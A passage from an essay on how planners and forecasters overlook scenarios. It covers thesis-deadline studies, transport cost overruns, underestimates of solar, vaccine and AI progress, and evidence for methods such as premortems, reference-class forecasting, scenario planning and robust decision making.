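People also neglect possible failures when they estimate how long their own work will take. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone, even when one knows how those turned out. In 1994 Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses, and also when they would finish if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could:

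| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Ordinary prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

In one study, about 30% of students finished their project by the date they had predicted, and just under half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went "as badly as it possibly could." Like the catch-all on the fault tree, that phrase covers many problems without naming them, and it does not bring to mind an unhelpful supervisor or a broken computer. When the researchers asked other students to think aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and rarely about possible problems or past delays. In a later study by the same researchers, students gave dates by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project, and only 45% met them.

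In a 2012 review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that people tend to underestimate how long large tasks will take but often overestimate how long small ones will. Most strategic plans involve large tasks.

Large building projects show a similar pattern. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

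Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that planners deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved, arguing that honest mistakes would go in both directions and shrink with experience. Yet most of the students erred in the same direction, even though they had years of practice at finishing assignments and no budget to win. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo therefore put more weight on sincere optimism. The planning scholar Martin Wachs found stronger evidence of dishonesty in interviews with forecasters, who described changing their figures because their superiors told them to. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how much of the 28% cost overrun it explains.

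Eliasson and Fosgerau showed in 2013 that costs would overrun even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose two possible railways would each cost $100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. A government that builds whichever looks cheaper will choose one estimated at $80 million three times out of four. The average estimate for the chosen railway is $90 million, and its actual cost is 11% higher than that. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the size of the overruns in 2018, arguing that comparing final costs with early estimates treats later changes to a project as forecasting errors.

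The remedy depends on why the estimates are wrong. Planners who are sincerely mistaken can correct their estimates by looking at a reference class of finished projects, but people who understate costs on purpose need a reason to stop.

### Nine plans for a puzzle game

A small exercise shows how an incomplete list can make a bad plan look good. Three junior AI alignment researchers played *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose players normally learn the rules by experimenting. For the exercise, each had to write a complete plan before making a move and put a probability on every step.

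When they reached a hard level, all three decided it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They put the chance of that assumption at about 70%, tried a plan that relied on it, and failed. Each then found another assumption and tried twice more. Their estimates stayed at about 70%, except that one person lowered a later one to 60%. All nine plans failed.

Their reasoning was partly sound. They knew the level had a solution, so if nothing else could work, the assumption had to be true. But they had ruled out far fewer possibilities than they thought. They gave too little probability to solutions they hadn't thought of, which made them too confident in the one idea they had. Planners have even less reason to think this way, because a real problem may have no solution.

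Three people are too few to show how common this error is. Nine failures would be extremely unlikely if each plan had a 70% chance of success, but the attempts were not independent, since each person made the same kind of guess three times on one level. If each person counts as a single trial, a true success rate of 63% would produce three failures about 5% of the time. The game's designer also made the levels counterintuitive on purpose. In a later group that included more experienced people, one person solved a level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

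### Failure that nobody notices

The three researchers at least found out that their plans had failed. Many planners never find out, because they can see whether people use their work but not whether it makes a difference. A research group can attract funding, readers and praise while working on the wrong problem, or on a solution that doesn't help.

From 1939, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave several hundred boys in Massachusetts an average of about five years of counselling, tutoring and other help to keep them out of crime. The organisers had paired each boy with a similar one and tossed a coin to decide which of them would take part. When Joan McCord traced the participants some thirty years later, about two thirds of those who answered said the programme had helped them, and without a comparison group it would have looked like a success. But the participants were more likely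 than the other group to have committed a second crime, and they had tended to die younger.

Strategic plans rarely have a comparison group. In 1940 the United States moved its Pacific Fleet to Hawaii to deter Japan. Japan did not attack for a year and a half, as one would expect if the deterrent was working. Schelling observed that a good deterrent can also be an excellent target, and that Japan would have called off its raid on Pearl Harbor if the fleet had not been there.

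People who work on the risks of advanced AI face the same difficulty, and some doubt that they can tell whether they are helping. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that for work on this scale, the odds of doing good rather than harm are probably worse than 51 to 49. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 49% chance of doing harm worth −100. Its expected value is 2, but if planners have overlooked one way it could do harm, and that moves one percentage point of probability from good to harm, the expected value falls to zero.

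## Why planners also miss faster progress and unexpected success

Planners can overlook good outcomes as well as bad ones. If other people solve a problem sooner than expected, an effort to solve it makes less difference than its planners thought. Most forecasters underestimated solar power, COVID-19 vaccines and AI, though they overestimated some other technologies.

### Solar power and the flat forecast

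The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios every year. In its central scenario of 2018, annual additions of solar capacity fell steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) argues that even the agency's most ambitious scenarios have been far too low. In the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, installations peaked at 657 gigawatts (GW) a year in 2040. By pv magazine's figures, the world installed 593 GW in 2024, already 90% of that peak.

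Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the IEA repeated the error each year by raising its starting point to match the latest data, then projecting that installations would stay at about that level. Suppose installations start at 100 GW a year and double every three years. A forecast of 100 GW a year is only about 21% too low in the first year, a gap that could be mistaken for one unusually good year of installations. Over ten years, the forecast totals 1,000 GW, while actual installations total about 4,400 GW. Annual updates hide this larger error because a new forecast replaces each old one before its worst years arrive.

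The IEA bases its long-range scenarios on assumptions about policy and doesn't present them as predictions, so some of the gap may reflect policies that governments adopted later. But its short-term forecasts have also been too low. In May 2020 it expected the pandemic to hit renewable energy hard. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that a year later the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar in 2021 by nearly 40%.

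The agency's 2025 outlook again shows annual solar installations staying fairly flat. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, its two scenarios average 540 and 650 GW a year up to 2035, on either side of the 2024 figure. The outlook could be right this time, since no market can keep doubling. If installations doubled every three years from 2024, they would pass 7,000 GW a year by 2035, but even pv magazine expects no more than about 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s.

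### When the vaccine would arrive

In the summer of 2020, researchers asked 28 vaccine specialists when the American or Canadian public would be able to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The specialists had an average of 25 years' experience, according to the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that their median answer was September or October 2021. Ordinary Americans and Canadians gave median dates of August and September 2021. Vaccines reached the general public in late spring 2021, closer to the "early 2021" given in media reports than to any of these dates.

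McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, combined the forecasts of 10 experts and 11 people with excellent records on the forecasting site Metaculus. In June 2020 the panel's median date for the first American or European approval of a COVID-19 vaccine was May 2021. It gave a 12% chance that any vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December. The Pfizer vaccine was authorised in America that December, with a reported efficacy of 95%. The panel's 80% range for the approval date did include that month, running from November 2020 to August 2022, and by September its median for an American emergency approval had moved to January 2021.

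Superforecasters changed their minds even more. In UnHerd (2020), the researcher Saloni Dattani reports that in May they gave a 5% chance that large-scale vaccination would be under way by April 2021, then 70% in September and 98% in December. If forecasts are well calibrated, events rated at 5% should later reach 70% no more than one time in 14. Otherwise, they would happen more than 5% of the time. One such jump could be bad luck, but it is some evidence that the first forecast was too low.

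### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
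|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had found something similar in forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI specialists' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

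Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% a year before then.

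The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

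Company leaders were the main exception. Todd thinks they were slightly too optimistic, and that their "six months" was best read as six to eighteen months. They had seen unreleased models but also had investors to impress, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy came from knowledge.

Other forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%, but the same forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 points. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Benchmarks may exaggerate progress in ordinary work because, as Naam points out, they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

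### Why the forecasts were too low

Many people think linearly about exponential growth. Todd admits missing that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. The same mistake can also lead people to underestimate bad outcomes. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, found that in April 2020, 140 British experts substantially underestimated how far COVID-19 would spread by the end of the year. This error fits a failure to follow compounding growth better than it fits general pessimism.

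Todd also gives a more defensible reason. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued.

The vaccine forecasters seem to have paid too little attention to how others would respond to an emergency. Dattani and McAndrew's team both suspect that the forecasters relied on how long vaccines normally take. But in 2020 funding was at a record level and companies ran several trial phases at once. One member of McAndrew's panel did predict in June that regulators would come under enormous pressure to approve something.

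Other people's responses can also slow a change down. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explains that when AI made scans cheaper to read, hospitals did more of them. He had also pictured all radiologists as being like one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to patients.

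Experts may also be cautious to protect their reputations. They risk more public trust by promising a vaccine too soon than by being too pessimistic. Dattani suspects that experts were managing expectations and that superforecasters believed them. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". People still bring up Hinton's radiology forecast ten years later.

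But the tournament rewarded accuracy, and its superforecasters still greatly underestimated AI progress. Ordinary people had no professional reputation to protect in 2020, yet they predicted nearly the same vaccine dates as the specialists. They may have picked up those dates from experts in the news, so the similarity is only weak evidence against the explanation.

### Hopeful about one's own plans, cautious about everyone's

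Students underestimate how long their theses will take, while vaccine specialists overestimated how long a vaccine would take. This may be because a personal plan needs every step to go right, whereas a shared goal may need only one of many attempts to work. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. If ten independent teams each have a 20% chance of making a vaccine, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Someone who bases the overall estimate on the chance of a single step or team succeeding will be too optimistic about the plan and too pessimistic about the vaccine. Tversky and Kahneman described both errors in 1974, using simple bets.

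The contrast is less clear when one includes forecasts that people seldom recall. Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about green technology:

| In 2024 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

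*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that an analysis of 64 AI questions in 2021 found weak signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did.

The tournament is better evidence than solar power or vaccines because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, while those two cases became famous as forecasting failures because their results were so surprising. But the tournament's four AI results are closely related, so they count for less than four separate surprises. Comparing students' theses with vaccine dates also cannot isolate the effect of forecasting one's own project, because the people and subjects differ too. To test that effect properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about their own projects and about wider trends.

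There is better evidence that forecasters stray too far from existing trends and are too sure of themselves. In the tournament, neither individuals nor the group's median did better than a rule that extended the current trend, although questions about slow-moving quantities gave the rule some advantage. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the right answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and conflicting that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. Optimists and sceptics were both overconfident.

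### What an early success does to an impact estimate

Let q be the chance that others will solve a problem in time without the effort, e the chance that the effort would solve it, and V the value of a solution. If the two chances are independent,

expected impact = (1 − q) × e × V.

Suppose that in 2022 a foundation considered funding software that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025. If it had used the superforecasters' 2.3% for q, the chance that someone else would succeed anyway, it would have counted 97.7% of its own chance of success as impact. If a better estimate of q was 60%, it should have counted only 40%, so it would have overestimated its impact by a factor of 2.4.

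An early solution also reduces the value of stopgaps. Suppose a testing service would save 200 lives a month from January 2021 until everyone could get a vaccine. A charity that thought this would happen at the start of October would expect to save 1,800 lives. If it happened at the start of June, the service would save 1,000.

Other efforts gain value when progress is fast, because they build on it. Solar power needs grids that can take the electricity, and TaiyangNews reports that gaps in grid integration are now holding it back. Vaccines need clinics, staff and freezers. Suppose a health ministry could spend $40 million to have these ready four months sooner, which would prevent $800 million of harm if the vaccine arrived early. The ministry should spend the money if the chance of an early vaccine is above 5%. Superforecasters gave early vaccination about that chance in May 2020, so the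 decision would have been close even on a forecast that proved far too pessimistic. At their September figure of 70%, the expected benefit would have been 14 times the cost.

### The fall of Baghdad

The invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when planners do not prepare for what follows a success. American forces crossed the border on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. Two months before the war, the Pentagon had set up an office to run the country afterwards. The office prepared mainly for refugees, hunger and burning oil fields, and none of these became the disaster it feared. It was not ready for a capital that was largely intact but had no working government or police. Looters stripped ministries, hospitals and the national museum, and American troops mostly did not stop them.

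The Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which had led the advance into Baghdad, complained in its after-action report that higher headquarters had given it no plan for the period after the fighting. In 2004 President George W. Bush used the phrase "catastrophic success" to mean that Iraqi forces had collapsed so quickly that many fighters escaped and fought on later.

The speed of the victory was only part of the problem, since a slower victory would also have required a plan for governing Baghdad. Before the war, a State Department project had warned that looting might follow the fall of the government, but the warning had little influence on the military plan. Nobody knows how much of the later violence better preparation would have prevented.

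## Methods for finding missing scenarios, and the evidence for them

Several methods are meant to help planners find missing scenarios before a plan begins. The simplest takes only paper and an hour of people's time. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, planners could have supposed that Baghdad had fallen quickly and that the occupation was already going badly, and written down why. The most elaborate method tests a plan in hundreds of simulated futures.

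### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After briefing the team on the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Then each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout, allows about an hour for the exercise.

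Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. In the premortem, a team member who had been silent through a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The premortem helped in this case because people said things they already knew but had kept to themselves. It is harder to show that a premortem uncovers failures nobody has thought of.

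In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who explained an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who explained it as a possibility. Whether the event was set in the past or the future mattered little. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been trivial. Klein cites this paper when he writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper only shows an increase in the number of reasons.

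Later experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. By Collins's account, a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing cons alone. Once the students had proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Since nobody carried out the plan, the experiment cannot show which level of confidence was right.

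In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared premortems with brainstorming. Teams of four to six experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to examine a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo, and a panel of senior academics scored their work. The premortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. This is the most direct evidence that a premortem can uncover a missing scenario, but the trial was small, with 101 participants in at most 25 teams.

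In a field trial, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, some with a premortem and some with a standard military method. With a premortem, they committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and took no longer to plan or finish. Two further experiments compared premortems with imagining a worst case. In the first, 72 people produced about as many reasons with either method. In the second, 82 people produced more with a premortem. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking about failure, however the question is worded.

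Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, the results of a premortem, or even the fact that one was held, may leak and weaken support for a strategy. Participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan, or to delay it while they try to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This protects the participants, but nobody can later compare the problems they listed with what went wrong.

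### Imagining that the plan has succeeded

The same exercise can also start by imagining that the plan succeeded. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to assess a university's plan to give people five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed clearly from the unrelated-task group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, premortems had about the same effect on confidence whether students did them alone or in groups, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a large difference.

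*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure in a premortem reduced overconfidence compared with imagining success. But participants blamed more of their imagined failures on outside causes, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. For someone with a health goal, this looks like making excuses. A strategist can't act on "bad luck" but has more use for other outside causes, because a rival's response is one of the things plans most often leave out.

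Neither set of trials tested the question that would have helped in Baghdad, which is what goes wrong after the goal is reached early. Planners who worry about unexpected success should ask it. Participants who imagined success instead explained why it had come about, which may simply strengthen their faith in the plan.

### AI forecasters that question themselves

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, looked for the habits that distinguish better AI forecasters. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions about events in the last months of 2025, along with an archive of web pages saved before the outcomes, which the agents searched and read for themselves. They also built a stronger forecaster using techniques such as averaging repeated forecasts and correcting for past miscalibration. On the 1,367 questions used to compare them, it had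 a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the best single agent. That improvement is slightly more than a forecaster would gain by raising the probability given to the correct answer from 50% to 100% on one question in 25.

Another AI model then ranked ten habits by how prominent they were in each forecaster's written reasoning. The table gives the share of forecasts in which a habit was among the top three:

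| Habit | Stronger forecaster | Three single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong | 37.8% | 4.3–9.5% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 1.6–5.1% |
| Considering rare shocks | 2.9% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Searching for information | 38.0% | 84.4–97.4% |

Liptay and colleagues conclude that the stronger forecaster differs mainly in examining its blind spots and considering rare shocks, although such shocks were prominent in fewer than 3% of its forecasts. They acknowledge that they imposed a structure on its written reasoning that the single agents lacked. Human experts thought this made the comparison on searching unrealistic, so the researchers left searching out of their main comparison. The same problem probably affects the other rows of the comparison, because each forecast has only three top places and something else must move up when searching drops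 out of them.

Averaging the forecasts of four single agents also produced more than a third of the improvement, without any new instruction to look for blind spots. To test whether self-questioning improves accuracy, researchers would have to add it to one forecaster and change nothing else. Liptay and colleagues note that this is difficult because an agent told to pay attention to something may not do so.

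Their case studies show more clearly how a missing scenario can affect a forecast. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a law on the circular economy (reusing and recycling materials) by the end of 2025. The house's leaders had repeatedly scheduled a vote and never held one, so the best single agent put the chance at 30%. It ran 17 searches about the bill's number and procedure, and none about climate. The stronger forecaster gave 70%, because Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and its government would want an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. On a second run, the single agent found out about the summit but still gave only 35%.

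### Using the record of similar projects

The agent had relied too heavily on the bill's history of delays. Planners more often make the opposite mistake and ignore such a history. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight more years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this, yet had given much the same estimate as everyone else.

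Reference-class forecasting turns Kahneman's question into a procedure. The planner collects finished projects that are similar enough to be informative and numerous enough to show a spread of outcomes. The planner then works out that spread and places the new project within it, moving away from the middle only for differences supported by good evidence. The planner does not have to think of every way the project could fail, because the outcomes of the finished projects already reflect failures that their own planners did not foresee.

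The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004, using figures drawn up by Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. Planners of a second tram line in Edinburgh raised their base estimate of £255 million to £320 million to allow for problems. Half of past rail projects had overrun by more than about 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Edinburgh therefore needed £357 million (255 × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80% chance. The city later combined parts of two planned lines, so there is no final cost to compare with these figures.

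In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method more broadly, using data from real projects to compare it with common ways of forecasting a project's cost and duration. It was the most accurate for both. It works less well if planners are dishonest, since anyone who expects an automatic 40% increase can lower the base estimate first.

A plan without precedent has no obvious reference class. Suppose a company expects the first commercial fusion plant to cost $5 billion. Fusion is a nuclear technology, and figures published by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner in 2023 show that nuclear power stations went over budget by 120% on average. But a fusion plant might also drive turbines with steam, as coal plants do, and fossil-fuel plants went over by only 16%. The first class implies a cost of $11 billion and the second $5.8 billion, so the choice of class can nearly double the estimate.

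Even a good reference class covers only cases where somebody made the effort, like the count of wars that followed arms treaties. To judge how much difference the effort makes, the planner still needs to estimate what would happen without it.

### Scenario planning at Shell

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. Pierre Wack, who led this work at the oil company Shell, described it in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. His team's first attempt, in 1971, combined obvious uncertainties such as high and low oil prices. Managers already knew that the future was uncertain, and the scenarios did not help them decide what to do.

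The team then separated what was still open from what was already bound to happen. Wack compared the second kind of event to a flood on the lower Ganges, which is certain days ahead once heavy rain has fallen upstream. In the early 1970s demand for oil was rising fast, while some exporting countries could already earn more than they could usefully spend and so had good reason to hold back production. The team therefore expected a sharp rise in prices. It also worked out what would have to be true for Shell's managers to get the steady growth and cheap oil they were counting on. It would take several miracles, including huge new discoveries and exporters willing to pump as much as their customers wanted.

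The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973. Wack believed that the scenarios had prepared Shell's managers to recognise the change and respond sooner than their rivals. He was an insider describing a famous success, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. The question about miracles is still worth copying because it makes planners defend the future they take for granted.

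Scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that when experts considered a set of alternative futures one by one, their probabilities could add up to well over 100%, as support theory predicts. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error because they could see how almost any of the futures might come true.

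Suppose a planner judges three rival scenarios separately and gives them 50%, 40% and 35%, a total of 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 reduces them to 40%, 32% and 28%, but leaves nothing for futures outside the list. Reserving 15% for those futures lowers the three to about 34%, 27% and 24%. This correction assumes that the planner overestimated every scenario by the same proportion, but the planner may have overestimated a vivid one by more.

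Many scenario planners avoid the problem by not using probabilities. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, describes scenario planning as a way to inspire creative thinking without assessing likelihoods. That is fine for finding a missing future, but a planner deciding how much to spend on it still needs a probability.

### Searching simulated futures for weak points

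Robust decision making also leaves the question of probability until later, but it uses a computer search instead of a handful of stories. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described it in a 2003 book. Analysts start with a plan and a model of the things the plan depends on. They run the plan through many combinations of assumptions and mark the runs in which it misses its goals. An algorithm then looks for conditions those runs share. The planners revise the plan to cope with these conditions, and the analysts run it again.

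In 2010, Lempert and David Groves published a case study of a water agency that serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's existing plan against 200 futures that differed in climate, demand and other conditions. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and coping with shortages cost more than $3.75 billion, which happened in 120 of the futures. The plan was most vulnerable when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the water available from elsewhere, and less rain soaked into the ground. Versions of the plan that let the agency monitor conditions and add measures as needed failed in fewer futures. Starting some water-efficiency work immediately helped further.

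The analysts chose the 200 futures to cover a wide range of conditions and did not try to include more of the likely ones, so these results do not mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The planners consider probability at the end, when they know which conditions matter. Suppose that spending $40 million on water efficiency now would save $200 million if all three dry conditions occur, and nothing otherwise. The agency should spend the money if it thinks the chance of those conditions is above 20%, which it can often judge without settling on an exact figure.

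The search covers only what the analysts put into the model. It can show that a plan withstands either a drought or a cut in imports but not both together, a combination people may miss even when they have thought of each. If the model has no earthquakes in it, the search won't show that one might break an aqueduct. Most of the evidence for the method comes from cases like this one, in which a revised plan does better in the same kind of simulation that guided the revision. The old and revised plans can't be compared in practice, because the agency can follow only one of them over the next thirty years.

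### Preparing for wrong predictions

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, assumes that long-range predictions about security will probably be wrong, however good they look. American armoured vehicles, he notes, were designed for a war with the Soviet Union, but the Army used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank burned a great deal of fuel where fuel was hard to deliver, and bombs buried in roads seriously threatened both tanks and personnel carriers. Systems for detecting biological attacks have a similar weakness, because they look for a short list of known pathogens and an attacker may be able to modify one or make a new one.

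Danzig wants the military to make most decisions faster and to postpone those that can wait until more is known. He recommends factories that can switch products quickly, equipment that is easy to modify, and more equipment built for a short life. He would also let the armed services and allied countries develop competing designs, so that at least one may suit a war that nobody predicted. Competing designs duplicate work, and forces with different equipment find it harder to operate together. Danzig accepts these drawbacks, arguing that the supposed efficiency of a single design depends on predictions that often fail.

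Whether adaptability is worth its price depends on the chance that the prediction is right. Suppose a specialised vehicle scores 100 in the war its designers expected and 30 in any other, while an adaptable one scores 80 everywhere. If p is the chance of the expected war, the specialised vehicle is better only when

100p + 30(1 − p) > 80,

which requires p to be above 71%. A planner who gives up on forecasting cannot make this comparison.

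CNAS makes a similar point in reply to Danzig, calling the choice between predicting and adapting a false dichotomy. Even deciding how much spare space, weight and power to leave in a new vehicle requires a guess about how much will change. Danzig recommends pursuing both adaptability and better foresight, though the reply describes him as preferring adaptability. His main objection is that the Pentagon spends heavily on prediction and hardly anything on coping when predictions fail.

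The case of roadside bombs in Iraq partly supports both sides. According to CNAS, officials had identified the danger to the Army's Humvees as early as 2003, but the Pentagon did not make mine-resistant vehicles a priority until 2007. It then fielded more than 10,000 in under a year, so factories could evidently adapt quickly once the Pentagon decided to act. CNAS argues that forecasts of how fast the attacks would grow could have led the Pentagon to act sooner. That is possible, but officials who had known of the danger since 2003 could also have ignored a forecast.

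### Choosing between the methods

The methods look for different things, and their costs differ as much as their evidence:

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Problems people know about but have not raised, and some new ones | About an hour, plus the risk of leaks | Small experiments on confidence and lists of risks, and one field trial with cadets |
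| Reference-class forecasting | The combined effect of failures, without naming them | Collecting data on finished projects | Good for the cost and duration of common kinds of project |
| Scenario planning | Futures that contradict what managers take for granted | A great deal of senior people's time | Mostly insiders' accounts, with experiments showing inflated probabilities |
| Robust decision making | Combinations of known conditions that defeat a plan | A computer model and skilled analysts | Worked cases, judged by simulation |
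| Building in adaptability | No scenarios, but it limits the damage from missed ones | Duplication, and worse performance if the prediction is right | Argument and military examples |

A premortem takes so little effort that it is worth trying on almost any plan, even though the evidence for it is modest. A model like the water agency's makes sense only when the stakes are high and people understand the system well enough to simulate it. Reference classes have the best evidence, but they help least with unprecedented plans, where adaptability is most useful.

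Planners who combine methods should avoid counting the same risk twice. If Edinburgh's planners had raised their budget to £400 million and then held a premortem, they might have thought of buried pipes that would be expensive to move. They should not have added the full expected cost of moving the pipes to the £400 million, because that figure was already based on the overruns of past projects, many of which had run into similar surprises. They could still have surveyed the route for pipes before digging.

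## Deciding when some possibilities have never been thought of

Even after a premortem and a long search for scenarios, planners will probably have missed something, and they still have to choose a plan.

A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because she knows every possible outcome and its probability. The foundation considering an epidemic fund faces uncertainty, because it can list the speeds at which the virus might spread but has to guess how likely each one is. Unawareness means never having thought of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

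Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. People can therefore be unaware of familiar ideas that have slipped their minds, as well as ideas that nobody has had yet. In one of their examples, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may leave the cactus alone, but not that it may eat native plants. A moth that Australia released for this purpose in the 1920s destroyed the cactus, but some other species the country introduced to control pests turned out badly. People can also be unaware of a plan's advantages. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative, and those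 who chose hydropower did not know that it would warm the climate much less than coal.

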